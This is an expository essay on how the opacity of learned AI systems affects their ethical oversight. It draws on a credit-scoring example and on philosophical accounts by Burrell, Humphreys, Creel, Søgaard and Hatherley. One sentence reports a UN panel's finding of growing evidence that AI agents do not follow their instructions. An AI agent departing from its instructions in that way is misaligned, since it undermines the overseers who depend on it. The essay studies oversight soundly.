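# Opacity of AI Systems and Ethical Oversight

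## Background: learned systems and ethical oversight

An AI system is opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge needed to understand how it produces its outputs. Many of the systems that now score borrowers, read medical scans and write software are opaque to everyone, including their makers. Yet banks have to decide whether to use these systems, regulators whether to allow them, and courts who pays when they do harm. These decisions seem to require an understanding that no one has, so people often conclude that such systems cannot be ethically assessed or governed. Whether that follows depends on what people don't know about a system, which people don't know it, and what they are trying to do.

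### From training data to a learned model

A programmer who writes a lending program by hand might include a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of income. Somebody chose that figure, and a critic can ask why it isn't 45. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. He complains that nobody programs the behaviour of the models made by Anthropic and its competitors in this way.

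Those models come out of training. Suppose a developer wants to predict which borrowers will default. The training data are past loans, each recorded as a list of numbers $x_i$ (income, debts, years at the current address) with an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise. The developer picks a type of function $f_\theta$ that turns an application into a predicted probability of default. The $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the function that training adjusts. At first they are arbitrary and the predictions are worthless. A learning algorithm then computes how wrong the predictions are on average over the $n$ past loans,

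$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as a prediction departs from the outcome. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers $L$, computes the error again, and goes on like this until the error stops falling or the developer stops the run. The function that remains, with its parameters now fixed, is the learned model.

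People decide which loans to include, which facts about a borrower to record, what kind of function to fit, and what to penalise, but nobody decides the value of any particular parameter. Amodei quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, are built in the same way on a vastly larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. In post-training, developers adjust the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. They then combine it with other software, such as content filters, web access and a chat window, to form a system. In the survey's example, GPT-5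 is a model and ChatGPT is a system. In what follows, "AI system" has a slightly wider sense, meaning the learned model together with the data, software, people and procedures through which an organisation uses it.

What can a person see by opening up a learned model? In one respect, everything. Anyone who has the file can read every parameter to the last decimal place, and can retrace every multiplication that led from an application to a score. For the simplest models this is nearly enough. A logistic regression, long a standard tool of credit scoring, computes

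$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}},$$

and each weight $w_j$ fixes how hard one input pushes the prediction up or down. If the weight on debt is large and positive, debt raises the predicted risk, and a loan officer can grasp that without further help.

A neural network that scores applications has no single part that shows why an applicant received a particular score. It passes the inputs through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a nonlinear function, and passes the result on. A weight in the third layer therefore multiplies a value that already combines many inputs, and its effect on the final score depends on how the rest of the network processes the same application. Explaining the score requires knowing which patterns in the application the network responds to and how they combine to raise or lower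 the score, which the individual weights don't show. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how general-purpose models, which have billions or trillions of parameters, get from a given input to a given output, and the techniques for trying rest on major simplifications.

### The tasks of oversight and who performs them

Ethical oversight of an AI system consists of four tasks: judging whether the system is acceptable before it is used, monitoring it in use, correcting it when it goes wrong, and deciding who is responsible for its effects. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* links opacity fairly directly to the last three. It describes algorithms that people can barely predict or interpret as hard to "control, monitor and correct", and adds that when several organisations and machines contribute to an outcome, it becomes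 hard even to detect a harm, let alone find its cause and assign blame.

Banks have used scoring models for decades, so they show how people carry out these tasks in practice. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US agency that supervises national banks, issued new guidance on models that covers validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products (OCC, 2026). Validation is the technical name for the first task. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank must generally validate a model before first using it, whether the model is its own or a vendor's. In November the agency added a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The framework has separate headings for testing, performance monitoring, accountability, vendor risk and internal audit (OCC, 2026).

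Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves. ("Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for AI.) According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets objects that the framework omits a basic principle of bank supervision, that boards and senior managers bear ultimate responsibility for their institution's risks. If the group is right, the gap lies in the fourth task and is unrelated to anyone's ability to interpret a neural network.

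No single body performs all four. Developers test a model before they sell or release it, and usually only they can retrain it. The organisation that deploys it chooses its purpose, monitors the results and can switch it off. Auditors, in-house or independent, check the work of both. Regulators set conditions and punish breaches, while courts mostly become involved after harm has occurred and decide who is liable. The people the system affects also have a role, since they are often the first to notice a mistake. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 gives this role a legal basis. Banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused applicant all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

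### A refused loan

Suppose a lender buys a scoring model from a vendor. An applicant fills in a form, and the lender's software sends her details to the model, which returns a 23 per cent probability of default. The lender refuses everyone above 20 per cent, so it refuses her.

The vendor has the training data, the learning algorithm, the test results and every parameter, but it cannot tell from the parameters why this application scored 23 and not 17. It also knows little about what the lender does with the scores or about the lender's customers, who may differ from the people in the training data.

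The lender knows its own cut-off, the applicant's file, and which of its past borrowers defaulted. It has probably never seen the training data or the parameters, which the vendor guards as trade secrets. It will never learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, even if it gets full access to the model.

The applicant knows her circumstances better than anyone, including facts that the application form left out or a credit bureau got wrong. But she does not know which facts counted against her, or whether people like her fare worse than others. A regulator can demand documents and figures from the lender and compare it with others, but it seldom examines an individual case until someone complains.

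The vendor could easily tell the lender what data the model was trained on, but nobody can explain what its parameters mean.

Outsiders can investigate whether a lending model treats some groups worse by examining its decisions. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe to compare a logistic regression with more complex models. The neural network predicted better, with an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer) of 0.792 against the logistic regression's 0.734. But it treated a marginalised group worse, with a disparate-impact ratio (the group's rate of favourable decisions divided by everyone else's) of 0.58. The logistic regression's ratio was only 0.67, even though the model was simple enough to read and its inputs excluded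 sensitive attributes, so a readable model may still be unfair. Ordinary inputs can stand in for the excluded ones. The US Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can work as such proxies, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

A similar real case concerned a phone contract worth ten euros a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that CK asked how the firm had reached its verdict, and that the dispute went up to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 27 February 2025 the court held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had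 used and how. The firm could not meet this duty by handing over the algorithm or listing every computational step, which is the kind of information that is abundant for a neural network.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons, and "you did not reach the qualifying score" does not count as one. The lender must say which factors counted against the applicant, but need not explain how or why they did. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, applied this requirement to opaque models. Under the circular, a lender that cannot give accurate reasons may not use the model, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, but this did not change the Act.

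### From computer ethics to agents

Concern about the opacity of computers predates learned systems. James Moor's 1985 article on computer ethics, a founding text of the field, emphasized that computers do their work out of sight. Programmers then wrote nearly all software by hand, so the hidden operations normally followed rules that a person had written. The traditional view of responsibility in software relied on this. The Council of Europe describes it as the assumption that engineers controlled the machine's behaviour "in every detail", to the extent that they could explain its design and function to someone else. Learned models weaken this assumption even for engineers acting in good faith.

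*The Black Box Society*, by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), brought the subject to a wide readership through credit scores, search engines and finance. A black box can be a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, or a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Pasquale argued that citizens live with both, because firms record them ever more closely and then judge them by methods they cannot examine. A bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the borrower will never find out exactly how the scorer arrived at it.

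Pasquale blamed this mostly on firms' choices. Firms hide how they work through "real" secrecy, such as locks and passwords, through legal secrecy, such as duties of confidentiality, and through obfuscation, as when a company answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. The result is opacity, which he defined as "remediable incomprehensibility". The word "remediable" is central to the book's political argument. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had called modern markets "unredeemably opaque", and Pasquale replied that some businesses encourage the ignorance on purpose, to keep regulators away. He argued that disclosure alone would not solve the problem, because financiers respond to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated. In that case, he thought regulators should limit the complexity itself, and perhaps ban any deal that its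 makers cannot explain to an outsider.

Much of this fits the refused loan, where trade secrecy explains most of what the lender and the applicant do not know, but it fits the vendor badly. Pasquale thought that secrecy mattered more than complexity in technology companies, which implies that someone inside the company knows the answer and could be forced to disclose it. No such person exists for a large neural network. Jenna Burrell separated the two cases a year later, in 2016, when she divided opacity into three forms, a division that many later works adopted.

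General-purpose models have since increased the risks in two ways. A small number of them now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a fault in one can appear in all the products built on it. Developers have also begun to turn models into agents, which plan, use tools such as a web browser, and pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. A lender can eventually compare a credit score with what the borrower did, but an agent takes a series of actions, each depending on the last, and some may be hard to undo by the time anyone reviews them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they do not. It adds that most states depend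 on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". Even experienced banking supervisors left generative and agentic models out of their April 2026 guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

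## Kinds of opacity and where they come from

The vendor, the lender and the refused applicant all fail to understand the same scoring model for different reasons, so a remedy that helps one may not help the others.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Burrell's three forms of opacity, which she set out in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), differ in their cause.

The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy. A firm may hide an algorithm to keep its lead over competitors, to stop spammers and fraudsters from evading it, or to avoid questions about discrimination. Someone inside the firm still understands the system, so the remedy is disclosure. A regulator can demand the code, and if publishing it would help fraudsters, an independent auditor can examine it in confidence. Pasquale's complaints about credit scorers are mostly about this kind of secrecy.

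Lack of technical skill is another cause. Few people can read code, and if a court ordered the vendor to send the applicant all its software, she would probably learn nothing from it. Burrell proposes education, so that more people can follow how programs work.

The remaining form of opacity comes from the scale of machine learning and the way it works, and it persists even for a skilled person with complete access. Training does not favour the few, nameable reasons people give for a decision. Burrell offered only partial remedies. Developers can simplify a model by using fewer inputs, institutions can keep machine learning out of the most sensitive decisions, and outsiders can test a model's decisions for discrimination without inspecting its internal workings.

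The applicant faces all of these causes of opacity, a lender with a good statistician faces secrecy and scale, and the vendor faces only scale. A disclosure law would therefore put the lender in roughly the vendor's current position. The lender would learn a good deal, such as which past loans were used in training, but it still could not explain a score of 23.

### A digit recogniser and a spam filter

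Burrell illustrated opacity from scale with two models small enough to examine whole.

One example is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 8×8 pixels, whose 64 brightness values feed into 25 hidden nodes, the units between input and output. These feed into the output nodes, one for each digit. Burrell drew the weights going into each hidden node as a small grey picture to see which parts of an image the node responds to. She did not find individual nodes matched to the features a person would probably mention when explaining how to recognise a digit, such as the two loops of an 8 or the bar and slanting stroke of a 7. When she trained the network again on the same data, the weights were different.

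Two networks can have different weights and still make the same decisions. If two hidden nodes swap places and keep their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same. Twenty-five hidden nodes can be arranged in $25! \approx 1.6 \times 10^{25}$ ways without changing the outputs. But training starts from random values, and different starting points can also produce networks that classify some images differently. An overseer who has only the two lists of weights cannot easily tell whether the networks decide differently or just have their nodes in a different order.

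The other model is a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words. It computes a score

$$s = b + \sum_{j=1}^{1899} w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if word $j$ occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, $w_j$ is that word's weight, and $b$ is a constant. Messages with a high enough score count as spam. Burrell tried the filter on a well-known kind of fraud, in which a stranger in Nigeria offers a share of a fortune in return for help. One might expect the word "Nigeria" to give such a message away. Its weight was about −0.002, which is close to nothing and slightly in the message's favour, while the weight of "our" was 0.50. After Burrell took the money and the word "please" out of one scam email, the filter let it through.

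"Opaque" may not be the right word for this filter. Anyone can look up the weight of any word, and Burrell could use the weights to find out which deletions would get a message past the filter. But she could not find a reason of the kind a person would give. People recognise this fraud by its story, while the filter registers only which words occur. So someone can predict and even manipulate a model without finding its decisions sensible. That may be good enough for a spam filter. A lender that has to give an applicant reasons is in a harder position, because accurate reasons can sound absurd, as "our" and "please" do here.

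### Steps that no one can survey

Burrell did not define opacity itself. The philosopher Eric Schliesser points this out in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, and adds that her opacity from scale is a variant of an idea that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, had worked out for computer simulations. (Schliesser thinks the idea is much older. He finds a version in Adam Smith, who wrote that the number of people whose work supplies an ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation".)

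Humphreys defined opacity twice, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, quotes both versions. In 2004 Humphreys called many simulations epistemically opaque on the ground that nobody can directly inspect or verify most of the steps between the initial state and the final one. His 2009 definition covers any process, and it names a person and a time. A process is epistemically opaque to a person $X$ at time $t$ if $X$ does not know, at $t$, all of its epistemically relevant elements. If $E$ is the set of those elements and $K_X(t)$ is the set of elements that $X$ knows at $t$, the process is opaque to $X$ exactly when

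$$E \not\subseteq K_X(t).$$

A scoring model can therefore be opaque to the lender but less so to the vendor, and it may no longer be opaque to the lender next year. The standard is also very demanding, because a single unknown element makes a process opaque.

Humphreys called opacity essential when $X$'s nature makes it impossible for $X$ to know all the elements. For instance, no human lives long enough to check a trillion multiplications. In *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, Boge describes a further grade that he and Paul Grünke added, fundamental opacity, where nobody at all could know every element.

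*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) restates the idea for current AI as the inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known desirable output "in a timely manner". Schliesser has in mind the person who must make the decision or answer for it. This adds a time limit that the 2009 definition lacks. A court with a year and a team of experts may be able to reconstruct a decision that a loan officer has ten minutes to review.

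Beisbart objects that Humphreys left the key terms vague. Knowing an element might require knowing that it exists, what it does, or whether its result is correct. It is also unclear what counts as an element. Beisbart's example is a climate simulation, which can be described coarsely as one computation that solves some equations, or finely as an immense number of additions and multiplications. If the elements are large, they are plainly relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know their results, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant.

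Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed solving this problem by treating a computation as an argument that justifies its result. They call a computation opaque to a person who cannot survey all the steps of the justification. The model is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which required a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations because no human could check them all by hand. On this reading, an element is relevant if someone would need to check it, and there are too many to check, however one divides them up.

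Beisbart accepts that this describes simulations correctly but finds it too narrow, and learned models support his objection. A simulation is supposed to solve certain equations, so it makes sense to worry about errors in the steps. Nobody doubts the scoring model's multiplications, and even if someone checked them all and found them correct, the vendor still could not say why the applicant scored 23. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its results arise. This is less precise than the 2009 definition, but it has the advantages for oversight of allowing for degrees and of making understanding the goal, which a list of steps may not provide.

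### The algorithm, the code and the run

Humphreys also said that one could make a complex model transparent by breaking it down into modular steps that are methodologically sound, both singly and when combined. Creel raises several objections to this in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Programmers already write most software in modules, so almost any program meets the first half of the condition, including programs that baffle their users. Tracing one path through a program shows little about the rest of it, and the easiest path to trace may end immediately in an error message. Slowing the computer down until a human could follow each step, as Humphreys had imagined, would not help either, because following a long program at that pace could take more than a lifetime, and even then the observer might not see how the steps work together.

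Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency, adapting the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

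Her example of functional opacity is climate models, which people write by hand. These models combine sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, sea ice, clouds and vegetation, which different groups often build separately. Programmers add patches, or "kludges", that have no basis in climate science but are needed to make the sub-models run together. After decades of patching, nobody can state exactly what algorithm the whole program follows. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, who first analysed these cases, thought that scientists should expect more patching in future. Ordinary maintenance had therefore made programs opaque to their own experts well before neural networks became common.

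Structural opacity can persist even when everyone agrees on the algorithm. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They compared outputs that should have matched, rather than reading the code line by line, and discovered coding errors that other users of the packages had not noticed.

Creel illustrates run opacity with telescopes on high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. A physicist who understood the algorithm and the code perfectly would still miss this. Creel puts biased data in the same category. Courts in the United States have used risk scores that count a defendant's past arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores reflect that difference. The bias is in the data, not the algorithm or the code,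 so an auditor has to ask how the police collected the data.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these kinds of knowledge without the others. In a small neural network, anyone with the weights can trace how the code produces a classification. The developers also know the learning algorithm, which they chose. But they do not know the rule the network has learned, so they mainly lack functional transparency.

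This is encouraging for an overseer, who may need only one kind of knowledge to address a particular worry. If the refused applicant suspects that a credit bureau confused her with someone else, the lender has to check the data used in her run, but it can settle the matter without understanding the algorithm.

### What a network has learned

Boge thinks that AI has also added a new kind of opacity. He distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how a network changes in response to its training data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned from that data. Simulations do not raise the problem of what-opacity in the same way, because scientists supply the theory themselves. In a physicist's model of a weight on a spring, one parameter stands for friction and another for the frequency of the swing, whereas a neural network's parameters are whatever values reduced the error.

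His example comes from particle physics. Spencer Chang, Timothy Cohen and Bryan Ostdiek trained a network to separate collisions that involve a new particle from ordinary ones. Physicists do this by using physical laws to calculate quantities such as the masses of short-lived particles. The researchers did not give the network these quantities. When they statistically removed information about the quantities from the data, the network failed, which suggests that it had found them on its own.

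The case shows that a network can learn something its makers did not put in, and that they can find out what it was. But Chang and colleagues knew what to look for, since mass was already the obvious candidate. If the network had relied on a quantity that no physicist had thought of, they would not have known what to remove.

Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, make the related criticism that Burrell and Creel concentrate on the inner workings of a system and so neglect what its users may want to learn from it. They distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity is a lack of knowledge about the system's structure and functioning, including its training data. Semantic opacity means that users cannot attach a meaning to the information a model stores or the inferences it makes. Link opacity means that the model does not provide enough information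 about the thing it models, such as the causes at work.

Link opacity can affect even readable models. Suppose the lender replaces its neural network with a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, and one branch rejects people who have moved house in the past year. Anyone can see from the tree why an applicant was rejected, but not whether moving house makes people miss payments or whether people who have just lost a job tend to both move and miss payments. The difference matters to a regulator assessing whether the rule is fair, and to an applicant wondering whether staying put would improve her chances.

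### Which properties make a model opaque

Researchers attribute the opacity of neural networks to various features. The philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard devised a way to test these explanations. His method uses two definitions, which Hatherley (2025) also adopts in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output $y$ for input $x$. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data.

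To test whether a property makes models opaque, Søgaard added it to a small model that is generally considered transparent and asked whether the model became opaque. Removing the property from a neural network would be a poor test, because another property might keep the network opaque. He started with small decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate from simple counts how strongly each feature of an input, such as a word in a review, points to each answer. These are thought experiments, and the verdicts rest on judgement.

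| Property added | What it means | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Outputs are not a simple weighted sum of inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal quantities have no set meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data, one after another | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

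Size can make even very simple models hard to understand. A naive Bayes classifier may label a short film review as positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, and a reader can grasp that. When thousands of words each contribute a little, no reader can keep them all in mind, although each contribution is as simple as before. The classifier remains training-transparent at any size because each of its parameters is a statistic, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "superb", that anyone can recompute from the data.

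Continuity and nonlinearity are easier to rule out as sources of opacity. A decision tree that splits people by whether they are taller than five feet uses a continuous measurement, yet it is easy to understand. Income tax with a tax-free allowance is nonlinear, since the rate changes at a threshold, but taxpayers can follow it. To test instrumentality, Søgaard imagined a tree with a compound variable, such as mass calculated from volume and density, and judged that it would still be clear.

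A small calculation can illustrate incrementality. Suppose a lender trains a perceptron, a simple model, on two past borrowers who both defaulted. The model describes each borrower by debt ($x_1$) and missed payments ($x_2$), measured so that 0 is average. Borrower A is $(2, 1)$ and borrower B is $(1, 2)$. The model predicts default when $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0$. Both weights start at 0, and whenever the model misses a default, the algorithm adds that borrower's numbers to the weights.

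If A comes first, the model computes 0, misses the default, and changes its weights to $(2, 1)$. It then computes $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$ for B, which is correct, so training ends. If B comes first, the same steps give weights of $(1, 2)$. Both models classify both borrowers correctly. Suppose a new applicant has heavy debts but very few missed payments, $(3, -2)$. The first model computes $6 - 2 = 4$ and predicts default, while the second computes $3 - 4 = -1$ and does not, so whether she gets the loan depends on the order in which the lender entered the two old files.

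Anyone can reconstruct what happened in training when there are only two files, but no one can when there are millions of examples in a random order that developers seldom record, even if the final model has only two parameters. Some methods, such as logistic regression, avoid this problem because they ordinarily have a single best set of weights, which a suitable algorithm will reach whatever the order of the data. Incremental training does not affect inference-opacity, however. A random draw could by chance produce the same weights without any training, and the resulting model would be exactly as easy or hard to read.

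Søgaard concluded from these results that neural networks are not opaque in any way that is unique to them. Other methods also produce large models, some of which learn incrementally and use quantities without a set meaning. One example is a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) whose trees grow as new data come in. He also hypothesized that no small model is inference-opaque.

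In his work with Grünke, Boge compared AI with the measuring instruments of high-energy physics, whose manufacturers only partly know how the devices behave. He concedes that every grade of opacity can occur without AI, but he still regards what-opacity as a new dimension.

Søgaard seems to have the better case on uniqueness. A large random forest trained on the same collision data might well pick up some stand-in for mass, and physicists would then have to ask the same question about it. His hypothesis about small models is harder to accept given Burrell's two examples. With ten output nodes, her digit network has $64 \times 25 + 25 \times 10 = 1{,}850$ weights, not counting constants, and her spam filter has 1,899. Size cannot explain why the filter is so much easier to read than the network, even if, as Søgaard could reply, both are too big to hold in mind. Each weight in the filter belongs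 to an English word, while the network's hidden nodes don't correspond to anything that anyone has named. Boge likewise observes that even in networks small enough to inspect, it is not clear at first what the individual units do.

The problem may be the test of instrumentality. Mass is a compound variable that people have understood for centuries, so adding it to a tree shows little about compounds for which nobody has a concept. Søgaard would answer that a patient reader can decipher any compound of two or three inputs, and that only compounds of many inputs are difficult. That is probably true, but it means that size makes models opaque partly by producing quantities that no one can interpret.

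This dispute affects what developers should do. If size is the only obstacle, they should look for a much smaller model that imitates the large one, and accept that smaller copies will be less faithful. They can sometimes remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but they would need to go further, because a network that began with a million would still have 50,000. If missing concepts are also an obstacle, even a tiny copy may remain puzzling until someone works out what its variables stand for, which is what researchers who interpret the insides of networks are trying to do.

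### When the model changes

All of these accounts treat the model as fixed, but vendors update their models. One reason is dataset shift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from the data it was trained on. For example, a hospital's patients might have different illnesses as its neighbourhood grows richer, or new software might record their details in another format. A model that used to perform well then starts making mistakes, and the vendor retrains it on newer data.

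Hatherley argues that this produces a further problem, update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, the current version gives output $y$ for an input when the previous version gave $z$. In his example, a doctor enters three facts about a patient and receives a diagnosis. After an update, the doctor enters the same three facts about a second patient, who is the same in every relevant respect, and gets a completely different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, since adding training data sometimes lowers a model's accuracy, overall or for particular groups. A doctor who works at two hospitals can get conflicting diagnoses on the same day if each hospital updates its own copy of the model.

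Hatherley classes this as a subtype of inference-opacity, which seems right, because someone who fully understood both versions would also understand the difference. With a logistic regression, the vendor can easily compare the versions by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, and might see that debt now counts for more and income for less. With a neural network, partial explanations of the two versions may not explain the change. The usual explanation methods cover only the current model's outputs. A doctor may learn from them that a shadow on the scan mattered, but not why it did not matter last month.

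The practical danger is that users learn when to trust a system, and an update makes that experience out of date. Hatherley cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which the joint performance of people and a model fell sharply after an update and recovered only as the users adjusted. Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score. For an old model $h_1$ and a new model $h_2$,

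$$C = \frac{\text{number of cases that both } h_1 \text{ and } h_2 \text{ get right}}{\text{number of cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

Suppose the old model is right in 900 cases out of 1,000. The new one is right in 930, including only 850 of the original 900. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 93 per cent, and $C$ is $850/900$, or about 94 per cent. The vendor can truthfully announce an improvement, but the doctors now face 50 errors in cases where they had good grounds to rely on the system.

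Developers can train for a high $C$, but Hatherley notes that this usually means giving up some of the gain in accuracy, and that medicine may have no agreed right answers from which to calculate $C$. He considers two other remedies. An explanation could compare the two versions directly, but it would be an approximation and might make users overconfident. An "update card" could list what has changed, but the cards would soon overwhelm staff if updates came every other day. Since none of these remedies works fully, he suggests that simpler, interpretable models may often be the best choice when the stakes are high, even if they are less accurate.

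Update opacity also complicates oversight. If a lender validates its model in January, the results apply to the January version. If a refused applicant complains in June, the lender needs the version it used to refuse her application, so it has to keep old versions. It can do this without understanding how any of them work.

### One problem or many

So far, "opacity" has covered trade secrets, patched code, corrupted data, nameless variables and forgotten versions. In *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, Beisbart (2026) asks whether it makes sense to use one word for all this. He collected statements by scientists about the opacity of machine learning. The scientists struggle, for instance, to predict accurately what their models will do. He then asked whether Humphreys's definition correctly explains such difficulties.

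Some models have too many relevant elements for anyone to know, but this accounts for only some of the symptoms. There are other causes, including that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of what their models do. Beisbart leaves open whether "opacity" is an umbrella term for all the difficulties or the name of one specific problem that does most to explain them.

For oversight, it is safer to use "opacity" as an umbrella term, provided that nobody assumes it identifies a specific problem, because, as Facchini and Termine point out, people with different purposes disagree about which models are opaque. Some neuroscientists who study vision consider neural networks more transparent than rule-based programs, because a network shows how brain-like parts could produce sight. A molecular biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision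 tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism. If "opacity" referred to only one specific problem, at least one of these groups would still have its problem but would need another name for it.

"Opacity" is an umbrella term, so someone has to find out which problem a particular system has. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists eight sources and suggests what to do about each.

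| Source | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Millions of interacting parameters | Simplify the model, or explain only what matters in context |
| Foreign representation | Patterns that match no human concept | Map them to known concepts, coin new ones, or use a transparent model |
| Missing skills | A layperson faced with code | Education, explanations suited to the audience, or reliance on experts |
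| Missing tools | No method yet for examining a system | Develop the tools |
| Lacking resources | Too little time, money or computing power | Increase the resources or reduce what the task needs |
| Dependence on others' expertise | Programmers who use software libraries they have not read | Collaboration and trustworthy institutions |
| Lost knowledge | Old programs that no current employee understands | Documentation, training, reverse engineering or replacement |
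| Intentional concealment | Trade secrets | Law, open-source software, reverse engineering or whistle-blowing |

Software can also become opaque when the people who understood it leave, even if it doesn't use AI. Many businesses still run programs in COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s. Most universities stopped teaching it decades ago, and the last generation of its programmers is retiring. These programs follow explicit rules that were once clear to the people who maintained them. The applicant's bank may well run her data through such a program before the scoring model receives them.

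Mann and colleagues also propose an order of questions for finding the cause of opacity. The investigator first asks whether someone is deliberately concealing the system, then whether it is opaque to the relevant experts. If it is opaque only to laypeople, the problem lies with their skills, knowledge or tools. If it is opaque to experts too, possible causes include complexity, foreign representation and dependence on colleagues.

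The order is sensible because concealment is the easiest source to recognise and often the easiest to remove. But Mann and colleagues point out that several sources can affect one system, so stopping at the first "yes" would be a mistake. A lender that did so would conclude that its vendor was hiding the model, negotiate for months for access, and receive a file of parameters that the vendor cannot interpret either.

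## The argument that opacity makes oversight intractable

A lender that holds a file of parameters nobody can interpret may decide that overseeing the model is hopeless. The reasoning behind that conclusion is short:

1. To oversee an AI system, someone must know how and why it produces its outputs.
2. No one can know this for modern AI systems.
3. Therefore, no one can oversee modern AI systems.

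The argument may conclude that oversight is hard, intractable or impossible. Oversight is hard if it takes more money, skill and time than the oversight of ordinary software, in which case a regulator can hire more staff. It is intractable if overseers cannot achieve it with the time, skill and access they can realistically have. Hiring won't be enough then, but the regulator might still insist on simpler systems. Oversight is impossible if no amount of time, skill or access would be enough, which leaves only a choice between using the systems without oversight and not using them.

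The conclusion can be no stronger than premise 2. Researchers often cannot trace how a large model reaches an output with present methods, which supports at most the claim that oversight is intractable. Proving it impossible would require an argument that also covers every future method, such as a mathematical theorem. Most writers who worry about opacity make much weaker claims.

### Moral decisions made in advance

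The Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab, asked people which of two groups a driverless car should hit if it had to hit one, such as young people or old people, or criminals or doctors. It collected more than 40 million answers. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, accepts that the answers reveal what people prefer, but argues that engineers cannot build those preferences into a car.

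The survey gives its participants perfect information about who is in the road and what each manoeuvre will do. A human driver at least sees the situation before deciding, whereas the designers of a driverless car must decide months or years earlier, without knowing what situations will arise or how the car will perceive them. Héder calls this the design-time knowledge gap. He thinks the opacity of neural networks would create much of the gap by itself, but he adds several other causes.

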